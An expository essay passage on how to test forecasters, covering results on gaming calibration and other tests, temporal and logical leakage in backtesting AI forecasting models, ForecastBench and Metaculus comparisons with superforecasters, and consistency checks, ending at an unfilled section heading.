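Suppose A is 3 and B is 1, so A² + B² is 10. Bob says 25% with a probability of one in four and 75% otherwise. If it rains, A² + B² becomes 13.25 if he said 25% and 9.25 if he said 75%. Weighted by his odds, the average is 10.25. If it stays dry, the results are 7.25 and 11.25, which have the same weighted average. So the sum of squares grows by only 0.25 a day on average, whatever the weather. After T days, neither count will typically be much above half the square root of T, which is 5 points after 100 days (5% of the days) and 50 points after 10,000 days (0.5%).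 Bob can use the same idea with finer forecasts.

A good calibration record is therefore poor evidence of expertise when the forecaster had a reason to aim for one.

### Why a stricter test doesn't help

The council might look for a better test, probably one that passes true experts whatever the truth turns out to be and reaches a verdict by a known date. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a strategic forecaster who knows nothing can game any test with these two properties. If a true expert always has at least a 95% chance of passing, the strategic forecaster can also have a 95% chance, or one as close to it as he likes, whatever the outcomes.

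A law is a complete set of probabilities for every possible sequence of outcomes. A true expert knows the law P that generates the outcomes and announces it. A strategic forecaster announces a law drawn at random according to some strategy ζ, and V(P, ζ) is his chance of passing when P is the true law. The proof assumes that every true expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, and it treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses P.

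1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal P first. The forecaster can simply announce P, so he passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. Suppose instead that the forecaster has to commit to ζ first, and the opponent then picks the worst P for him. This looks much harder for the forecaster.
3. The minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference when players can randomise: max over ζ of min over P of V(P, ζ) = min over P of max over ζ of V(P, ζ) ≥ 1 − ε.
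4. So a single strategy ζ passes with probability at least 1 − ε against every law. Some laws make one particular sequence certain, so ζ must do this well on every sequence.

The third step requires the council to decide after a finite number of outcomes, so that a tiny change in the law makes only a tiny change in the chance of passing. It also requires the opponent's set of laws to be closed under averaging, meaning that if the opponent mixes two laws, the mixture is also a law that a true expert could announce and pass with. The set of all laws meets this second condition, but a smaller set might not.

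The proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but not how to compute it. Bob needs only two counts and a source of random numbers to pass the calibration test. For other tests, he may be unable to compute a winning strategy, and some researchers have found tests that screen out ignorant forecasters with limited computing power.

The council can't solve the problem by choosing at random from several tests either. If each test passes true experts, the same argument applies to the forecaster's average chance of passing.

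### Beating a benchmark by ruling out one history

Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The council picks a benchmark law, waits for n yes-or-no outcomes, and passes the forecaster if those outcomes were more probable under the forecaster's law than under the benchmark.

Suppose the test covers three winters, each with or without high water, and the benchmark gives each of the eight possible histories a probability of 1/8. Bob picks one history at random, say "high, low, high". He calls it impossible and gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/7. Since 1/7 is more than 1/8, he passes unless the history he ruled out occurs. He picked it at random, so his chance of passing is 7/8, or 87.5%, whichever history occurs. With n outcomes there are 2ⁿ histories, and his chance is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For ten outcomes that is 99.9%.

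The council could defeat this trick by passing a forecaster only if the history was, say, at least 20 times as probable under their law as under the benchmark. Bob would fail, because his law gives the history only 8/7 times the benchmark's probability. If the benchmark is correct, no forecaster can have more than a 5% chance of passing. A forecaster's probabilities add up to 1, so the histories to which they give at least 20 times the benchmark's probability can have a combined benchmark probability of at most 1/20.

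But this stricter test also rejects a true expert if the river behaves much as the benchmark predicts. The council can accept that risk only if it believes the true law is very different from the benchmark, which is already a belief about the river.

### What the council has to assume

Pomatto uses the term "paradigm" for the set of laws that the tester considers possible. A paradigm is testable if, for any small ε, there is a test that ends in finite time and meets two requirements. First, an expert who knows the true law passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Second, for every strategy a strategic forecaster might use, there is a law in the paradigm under which that strategy passes with probability at most ε.

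To find out whether a paradigm is testable, imagine a Bayesian observer who knows the paradigm and nothing else. The observer gives each law in the paradigm some weight, called a prior and written μ, and forecasts using the weighted average of the laws, written Q_μ. Pomatto proves that a paradigm is testable if and only if, for every ε above zero, there is a prior μ such that

‖Q_μ − P‖ ≥ 1 − ε for every law P in the paradigm.

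The distance ‖Q_μ − P‖ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two laws assign to any event. So the observer's forecasts must be very different from those of anyone who knows the true law. If they are, the council can pass a forecaster when the history was more probable under the forecaster's law than under Q_μ. (Strictly, the prior may also give weight to laws that the paradigm only approaches as a limit.)

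For example, suppose the council is sure that 100 widely separated river gauges are independent and all have the same chance of high water this winter, but has no idea what that chance is. A Bayesian who treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible gives each possible count of gauges with high water, from 0 to 100, a probability of 1/101. The council therefore passes a forecaster if the chance they stated gave the actual count a probability above 1/101.

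If the true chance is 50%, an expert who says so passes when the count is between 40 and 60, which happens 96% of the time. Any chance Bob announces passes for at most 21 of the 101 possible counts. If someone drew the true chance at random, Bob would pass at most 21% of the time, even if he chose his announcement at random. So whatever his strategy, there is some true chance at which he passes at most 21% of the time. With 10,000 gauges, this limit falls to about 3%.

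Bob's earlier trick fails here because the council assumes something about the domain and accepts only laws in the paradigm. "Anything except this one history" isn't a law with a single unchanging chance, so the council rejects it at once.

That assumption can make the council reject a forecaster who is right. Suppose the consultant correctly believes that gauges below cleared forest have a higher chance of high water than the others. Her law is outside the paradigm, so the council rejects her before it sees any outcomes. A council that wants to test the engineer against the consultant can't build the engineer's main premise into the test.

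A narrow paradigm makes testing easy but leaves the expert with little to add. Olszewski and Sandroni also point out that if Alice knew the outcomes were independent and all had the same chance, she could estimate that chance from the data and would have little need for Bob. The council could make this estimate from last winter's count.

Pomatto shows that some broader paradigms are testable too, including all Markov processes, in which the chances for the next outcome depend only on the current one. But broad paradigms give weaker protection, because a strategic forecaster is only sure to do badly under some law in the paradigm, and in a large paradigm that law may be far-fetched. Pomatto also assumes that strategic forecasters judge each strategy by its worst case. If Bob values passing at 1 and failing at −1, a guaranteed 21% chance of passing is worth −0.58 to him, so he doesn't take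 the test. A more optimistic Bob might take it.

Some small paradigms aren't testable. For example, if the possible laws disagree only about the first outcome, later data can't distinguish an expert from a strategic forecaster. A dispute about whether one great flood will happen is close to this case.

### Asking for a complete theory

The council might avoid assumptions about the river if it gave up the deadline. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found the first such test in 2006, and *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents another. The forecaster has to state at the start what he would predict after every possible course of events, including those that may never happen.

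In Pomatto's example, Bob announces a law for an endless sequence of white and black swans. Alice can always find a number n large enough that, according to Bob's own law, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a black one appears later. She rejects Bob only if this happens, so a true expert fails less than 5% of the time. Suppose Bob instead picks at random from a list of laws, and Alice's largest n for that list is, say, 1,000. If the first black swan then appeared after more than 1,000 white ones, she would reject every law on the list. Bob had a strategy for the calibration test that was safe on every sequence, but picking from a list does not give him one here.

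This is a weak safeguard for a council. If the first n swans are white, Alice has to wait until a black one appears, so she may never reach a verdict. Bob may also think a black swan is too unlikely after 1,000 white ones to deter him.

Alice needs Bob's complete law, including what he would have said after other histories, because it lets her tell apart two forecasters whose actual forecasts were identical. Forecasters usually announce one probability at a time, and Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a strategic forecaster can then pass any test that is unlikely to reject someone who knows the true probabilities, even if the tester has unlimited data. It might therefore be useful to ask the consultant now what she would predict for next winter if the river floods this winter, and what she would predict if it doesn't. But if the council also needs a verdict by a fixed date, Sandroni's theorem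 applies again.

### Setting experts against each other

A council that hears two experts can use each to check the other. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration. Suppose that on many occasions the engineer says 40% while the consultant says 30%. The frequency of high water on those occasions can't be both 40% and 30%, so at least one of them will fail. The ordinary calibration test would mix these occasions with all the others on which the engineer said 40%, and his errors might cancel out.

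A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. If a true expert takes part, a strategic forecaster will fail under all but a "small" set of true laws. "Small" is meant in a topological sense, and a set that is small in this sense can still be probable. The paper that proves this also proves that, for any law, the sequences on which its forecasts are calibrated form a small set, although a true expert who announces that law is certain to be calibrated. So the council can't tell from this result how likely a strategic forecaster is to fail.

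The method is much less reliable if neither expert knows anything. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters can't both pass if they act independently, except on a small set of outcome sequences. But it sometimes rejects true experts, and two ignorant forecasters can still pass it by coordinating their random choices. Rejecting some true experts is hard to avoid. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) that if a test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, several ignorant forecasters can independently produce forecasts that are all likely to pass it.

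The comparison is therefore most useful to a council that already has reason to think one of the experts knows the river. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein studied this case, using a test won by the forecaster who gave the actual outcomes the higher probability. An ignorant forecaster can't guarantee a win because he doesn't know what the informed one will say, so the council should collect both sets of forecasts before it shows either expert the other's.

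### A tester with beliefs of its own

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, thinks the usual requirement that a test pass a true expert under every conceivable law is too strong, because it includes laws the tester considers almost impossible. Stewart argues that only someone with an extreme aversion to unknown odds would insist on it. An ordinary council has some idea of how rivers behave, and might accept a test that fails true experts only in cases the council thinks unlikely.

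In Stewart's test, the council makes its own forecasts from its prior and updates them as the outcomes arrive. An expert passes by meeting two conditions:

- The expert's forecasts eventually give the observed outcomes a higher probability than the council's do, and stay ahead.
- The expert's forecasts keep differing from the council's by enough that the squared differences add up without limit.

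The second condition prevents Bob from passing by gambling until he is ahead and then copying the council's forecasts forever. It makes his probability of passing zero under the council's prior, whatever his strategy. A true expert fails only if the council quickly learns the right probabilities by itself, in which case it has little need for the expert.

The test doesn't work for every prior. Suppose the council is certain that one of two laws is true and gives each a probability of 50%. Bob can pick one and will be right half the time. The council is in roughly this position if it is sure that either the engineer's 1% or the consultant's 2% is correct. Agreement with one of those figures then shows very little, since anyone could have picked it.

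### Calibeating

Calibration alone doesn't show skill, so Foster and Hart recommend in *Calibeating* (2022) that experts be judged by the Brier score, B = K + R. Both parts are calculated by grouping the days on which the forecaster gave the same probability. K, the calibration score, is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its group. R, the refinement score, measures how much the weather varies within each group.

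In their example, it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. Someone who says 50% every day has a K of 0 and an R of 0.25. Someone who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has a K of 0.0625 and an R of 0. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has found the pattern, and scores much better.

A strategic forecaster can always bring K close to zero, but he can't generally do the same with R. Even so, the council can't set a pass mark without knowing how predictable the weather is, which takes domain knowledge. If each day independently has a 50% chance of rain, even a perfect expert's Brier score will be about 0.25 in the long run, the same as that of someone who always says 50%.

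The council can, however, improve an expert's forecasts without knowing anything about rivers. Suppose the consultant has often said 70%, and high water followed 40% of the time. The next time she says 70%, the council should read it as 40%. If the frequency stays the same, the average Brier score for these forecasts falls from 0.33 to 0.24. Foster and Hart prove that if the council always replaces a forecast with the past frequency of high water after that forecast, its score will in the long run be at least as good as the consultant's score minus her K, whatever the outcomes. They call this "calibeating". Someone who sees the consultant's forecasts before making their own could use the same correction to appear to know more than she does.

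The later paper *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee for any proper scoring rule by running a separate learning algorithm for each probability the expert uses. The bound on the total extra loss grows with the number of different probabilities, so an expert who uses a hundred of them may take much longer to correct than one who uses five. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that forecasts that are calibrated by the Brier measure are also calibrated under every other bounded proper rule. But one set of forecasts can calibeat another under the Brier score and fail to do so under a different rule. To get the calibeating guarantee for all bounded proper rules at once, a forecaster has to group days by both sets of forecasts together. This matters because each decision problem has its own scoring rule, based on what the decision maker loses by acting on a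 wrong forecast.

### Do the theorems matter in practice?

The impossibility results cover worst cases, in which the forecaster knows the test, gaming it takes no effort, and the council refuses to turn away any conceivable expert. Real forecasters often have clients who would notice if their forecasts were useless. A track record can still be meaningful. For instance, when the auditors of climate forecasts asked for a comparison with a no-change baseline, the result was informative because the projections were definite about the temperature and could have been less accurate than the baseline.

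The warning about calibration is practical, though, because the method for faking it is simple. The theorems also show that the council must risk turning away some true experts, risk letting in some people who know nothing, or commit to a belief about the river.

Recent papers replace some of the extreme assumptions. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), faking takes effort. An employer keeps a candidate on probation and decides at each moment whether to hire them, fire them or continue testing. An incompetent candidate can work to produce misleading evidence, so the employer has to limit how intensively she tests to discourage this. If she can't commit to a testing plan in advance, she either reaches the right decision after a harmful delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake. A council that needs to approve a levee this year may have to risk a mistake too.

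*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers how to judge decisions instead of forecasts. A government chooses and an opposition recommends, but the public sees only the results of the government's choice. If the town builds the levee, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. Babichenko assumes that one side knows everything the other does and more, and that both want only to be judged the better informed. If they choose at the same time, the public can identify the better-informed side in the long run by scoring each decision and averaging the scores. If one side responds to the other, no such scoring method works in general. For a series of risky projects that the government can accept or reject, such a method does work if the opposition speaks first, but not if the government does. The town's residents should therefore get the opposition's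 recommendation on record before the council votes.

Even then, the test can lead to worse decisions. For example, a council that wanted above all to prove it understood the river might build a levee the town didn't need. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and tossing a coin already achieves half.

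## How can an AI forecaster be tested if it may have seen the outcomes?

Before testing the consultant on past winters, the council can usually find out which ones she has studied. This is harder with an AI system, because its developer trained it on a vast amount of internet text, up to a date called the training cutoff. That text may include news reports of the floods the council wants it to "forecast".

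The safest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. But this can take months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the system. Researchers therefore often run backtests, in which they ask a system to forecast from a past date and score it on what happened next. They get results the same day, but they risk temporal leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system.

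### Questions that give away their answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem it calls logical leakage, in which the fact that a question can already be graded reveals its answer. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade your answer, the correct answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure it was no. The same problem affects realistic questions, such as a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, used in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows when the test is taking place can work out that the answer is no.

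When researchers test a forecaster only on questions that have already resolved, their selection can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another had resolved early, so answering them took no forecasting. Testers can avoid this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. A council running a backtest in 2026 should leave out "Will the river reach the houses before 2030?", because the question could only have resolved to yes by then.

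Some researchers get more questions by having a language model write them from old news articles. But newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a question's details can give away its answer. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask unless one had been found there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set it came from are too specific in this way, though they admit this is a subjective judgement.

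They also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer the questions without any news or other background. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same approach reached only 55% and 59%. A high score on the news-based set could therefore come from how the questions were written.

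### Search filters and cutoff dates

Many AI forecasters search the web before they answer, so a tester has to restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. Search engines do this badly because a website may update a page without changing its date, or show today's headlines beside an old article. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024.

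Even when pages are correctly dated, their order in search results can leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 ranked pages about American politics prominently, although people came to associate that date with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Paleka and colleagues give several examples like this but don't estimate how often it happens. They suggest searching an archive of pages saved at the time, using simple keyword matching that doesn't draw on later knowledge.

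A tester might instead use only events from after the training cutoff. However, developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

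The model's release date is a safer boundary, as long as nobody later adds recent facts to its instructions. But it leaves very few questions for testing a new model, and they cover only short periods.

### Copied forecasts and lucky bets

A system can also get a good score without seeing any outcomes, by copying human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On Manifold, for example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A system that has read the market's page can repeat its probability and appear to match human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues recommend giving the system the human forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

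Rankings can reward gambling too. To adapt their coin example to rivers, suppose a test covers many river gauges in one winter. In a wet winter, each gauge has a two-thirds chance of high water, and in a dry winter each has a one-third chance. The two kinds of winter are equally likely, so a forecaster who knows nothing else should say 50% for every gauge.

| Forecast for every gauge | Expected Brier score, wet winter | Expected Brier score, dry winter | Average |
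|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but if the test has enough gauges and both gamblers take part, one of the gamblers will almost certainly win. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current AI systems gamble like this, but they quote the human winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. A tester can make gambling less attractive by repeating the test over several periods with different starting dates, because a gambler is unlikely to win them all.

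### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the tester suspects that it remembers their outcomes. But *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can't distinguish memory of the outcomes from legitimate recent knowledge. A hydrologist who stopped reading the news in December would forecast January's floods better than the following autumn's, even though she had seen neither outcome.

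Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's published cutoff. If the published dates are right, the models can't have memorised any of the answers. They measured how far each model's Brier score improved on the crowd's. As a check, they compared this improvement between the earlier and later halves of each model's questions. Four of the five models failed because they did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061.

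The models' test periods differed in length. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to questions that resolved between March and July 2026, the gaps shrank to 0.017 or less and none was statistically significant. This suggests that the gaps depended on how much time each test covered, and makes it less likely that one developer had published a badly wrong cutoff.

They also prove that collecting more scores doesn't help. Write m for the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, and m₀ for the score it would have had using only legitimate information. The inflation due to leakage is

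B = m₀ − m.

The tester can observe m but not m₀. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage doesn't make the average score worse before the cutoff and has no effect after it. They don't restrict how the model's legitimate performance changes over time, so the tester can't infer m₀ from scores after the cutoff. That means m₀ could be anything from m to 1, the worst possible Brier score. The scores therefore don't identify B, which could be anything from 0 to 1 − m, and adding more questions doesn't narrow this range.

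For example, if a model scores 0.15, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is far-fetched, because the model's honest forecasts would have to be completely wrong every time. If we assume the model would honestly do at least as well as someone who always says 50% and so scores 0.25, B could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, and the model might have no skill.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage either. The earlier questions may have been harder, with leakage raising their scores to the level of the later ones.

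### How much is a partial memory worth?

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Suppose its honest forecast would be p and the outcome is y, which is 1 or 0. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, so the new forecast is (1 − w)p + wy. The error shrinks from p − y to (1 − w)(p − y). If the honest Brier score was b, the new one is (1 − w)²b, and the improvement is

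b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²).

Suppose the model, with no memory of the outcome, would have given a 30% chance that the river would flood a town, and the river did flood it. The model's Brier score would have been 0.49. If a vague memory of a news report moves the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5), to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12. That is 75% of the improvement a perfect memory would have produced. Even w = 0.3 produces 51% of it.

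The formula also shows that leakage matters most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. If the model would have given the flood a 90% chance without having seen the outcome, b is only 0.01, so even a perfect memory can improve the score by just 0.01. An average rate of contaminated questions can therefore be misleading.

Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leaked outcomes by planting them in a model's training data. They further trained two copies of a version of the open model Qwen3.5 on the same amount of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other's. Sixteen documents improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. On questions with no planted documents, the two copies' scores did not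 differ significantly.

With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula roughly predicted this pattern but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read. The formula also assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth, but a misleading report can move it away.

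### Two ways to measure leakage

To measure leakage, a tester needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

One test compares a model's forecasts of events just before and just after its training cutoff. The model's legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, but it can't have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff, so the size of any sudden drop in performance there measures the leakage. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that performance without leakage would change smoothly through the cutoff, and that the tester has the right date. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, and can miss some even there, because the training text may contain few reports from the final weeks before it.

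The drop at the cutoff can also overstate how much leaked outcomes helped. In the test with planted leaks, the copy that had seen the outcomes had a drop of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy, but seeing them improved its forecasts by an average of only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so this copy had also learned to favour that answer, which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the drop larger.

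The other source is a clean control, meaning a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.19 after it, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same questions. The tested model got worse by 0.05 and the control by 0.03. The extra 0.02 is the estimated leakage, so the tested model's corrected score before its cutoff is 0.16. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without leakage both scores would have changed by the same amount. The two models don't have to be equally good.

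A poorly chosen control can produce a false alarm. When Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate was 0.055. When they used GPT-5, which they had chosen as a better match, the estimate was not significantly above zero. Even GPT-5 failed one check of how well its performance tracked Qwen's over time.

Zhang and Stadie found little clear evidence of leakage in current models. Four leading models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs relative to models from other companies. They then compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with forecasts that other OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is evidence of leakage, though it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Using the same method, they also found drops of about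 nine percentage points for two older models on programming problems, where other researchers had already documented contamination.

The clean-control method found no significant leakage in five models for which a simple before-and-after comparison had suggested it. But the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Sixteen planted documents per question had improved the score by only 0.04, so a model could have seen a good deal about the outcomes and still passed.

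### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

An AI system can't have seen outcomes that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives AI systems new questions about the future. It generates half of them, called "dataset" questions, from templates. One example is whether a share price will be higher on a later date. The other half, called "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

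In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, while *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

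The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered others since. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know the types of dataset question and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters had not seen them before and had little time to answer. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

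Copying is still possible on live questions. ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price with each market question, and the superforecasters saw one too. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what that price is worth on the benchmark's scale, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
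| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). With so many entries, chance alone could produce about two results like these, and neither is significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. On these questions, "as good as a superforecaster" means a fairly small improvement on the public market price.

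### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus prevents one kind of copying by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, which it calls bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots, which it selects by their results on other questions. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' scores so far:

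| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The two teams scored nearly the same in both 2026 tournaments, but one may still be better. The spring tournament compared them on 99 questions, and the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, which allows for a modest advantage on either side. These results are for teams of the best bots. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that single models, all given the same prompt, could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

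Metaculus also broke down the spring results by question type. The bots scored −2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on 9 multiple-choice questions and 3.5 on 21 questions with numerical answers. These samples are too small to show where bots are strongest.

A team's score depends heavily on which bots are in it. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of the best ten. A council that averaged the forecasts of whatever AI systems it could find might do much worse than the headline result suggests.

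On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

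The Cup is weaker evidence about the best humans than the team comparison, because anyone can enter and the strongest forecasters may not take part. It also has hundreds of entrants but only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck and bold bets can decide the winner. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by someone who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Three AI systems in the top five are more impressive than one, but less so if they all made the same bets.

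### What the live questions don't cover

ForecastBench's questions are unevenly spread across subjects. In an early count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,353 of 6,402 questions were about security and defence, nearly all of them generated from two templates about whether violent events in a country would increase. Only 98 were about the environment or energy, and 52 of those were about whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on a later date. Metaculus covers more subjects, from elections to space. But the professionals answered only 99 of the 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, which leaves few for most subjects.

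Like the Good Judgment Project's tournament, these tests cover short periods (four months for the Metaculus Cup) and provide little evidence about forecasts of rare events. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but a system can do well on these by repeating the market price, and the council won't have a market price for its own river.

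The council also needs to know how much damage a flood would do with and without the levee. Forecasts of what would happen under a given condition are called conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The staff thought that AI systems had probably improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

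Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the levee's effect. Towns that build levees may have more floods than towns that don't, because they build them where the danger is greatest. Researchers can't observe the same river both with and without a levee, so the institute is testing whether AI systems can distinguish an action's effects from the circumstances that led to it in Freeciv, a strategy game. There, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They will still have to assume that a system's skill in the game carries over to the real world.

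## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

The council has to vote on the levee this year, but nobody will know for thirty years how good the forecast behind it was. Track records and live tournaments help less here, since most of their questions resolve within months. Some checks require no outcome, and others substitute an earlier one.

### Forecasts that can't all be right

Suppose the council asks an AI system three questions in separate conversations. The system gives a 60% chance that a storm heavier than any on record will hit the valley in the next thirty years. It gives a 50% chance that such a storm, if it comes, will bring the river to the houses. It gives a 40% chance that both will happen. But the first two answers imply a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of both, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The council can see this without knowing any hydrology, though it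 can't tell which number to change.

Every rule of probability provides a check of this kind. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten, including these:

- An event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- An event can't be more likely than something it implies, so a flood by 2030 can't be more likely than a flood by 2040.

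Even a good forecaster may say 48% one day and 50% the next, so hardly any would pass a check that required the numbers to match exactly. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of an inconsistency by imagining a trader who bets against the forecaster, with the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, she receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss, and a bet on a conditional question is off if the condition isn't met. She can guarantee a profit exactly when the prices are inconsistent, and the largest profit she can guarantee is the "arbitrage" measure of the inconsistency.

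Against the AI system, she should move the three prices to about 63%, 55.5% and 35%, which are consistent with each other.

| What happens | Bet on the storm | Bet on a flood if the storm comes | Bet on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm and flood | 0.045 | 0.104 | −0.138 | 0.011 |
| Storm, no flood | 0.045 | −0.117 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| No storm | −0.072 | off | 0.083 | 0.011 |

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the system narrowly fails. They chose this threshold because a forecaster would score about 0.01 by giving one party a 50% chance of winning an election and its only rival a 60% chance.

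The measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily when probabilities are extreme. If someone gives a flood a 1% chance and no flood an 89% chance, the total is also ten points short of 100%, but the trader can guarantee more than five times as much profit as in the election example. This suits rare events, for which the difference between 1% and 11% matters a lot.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

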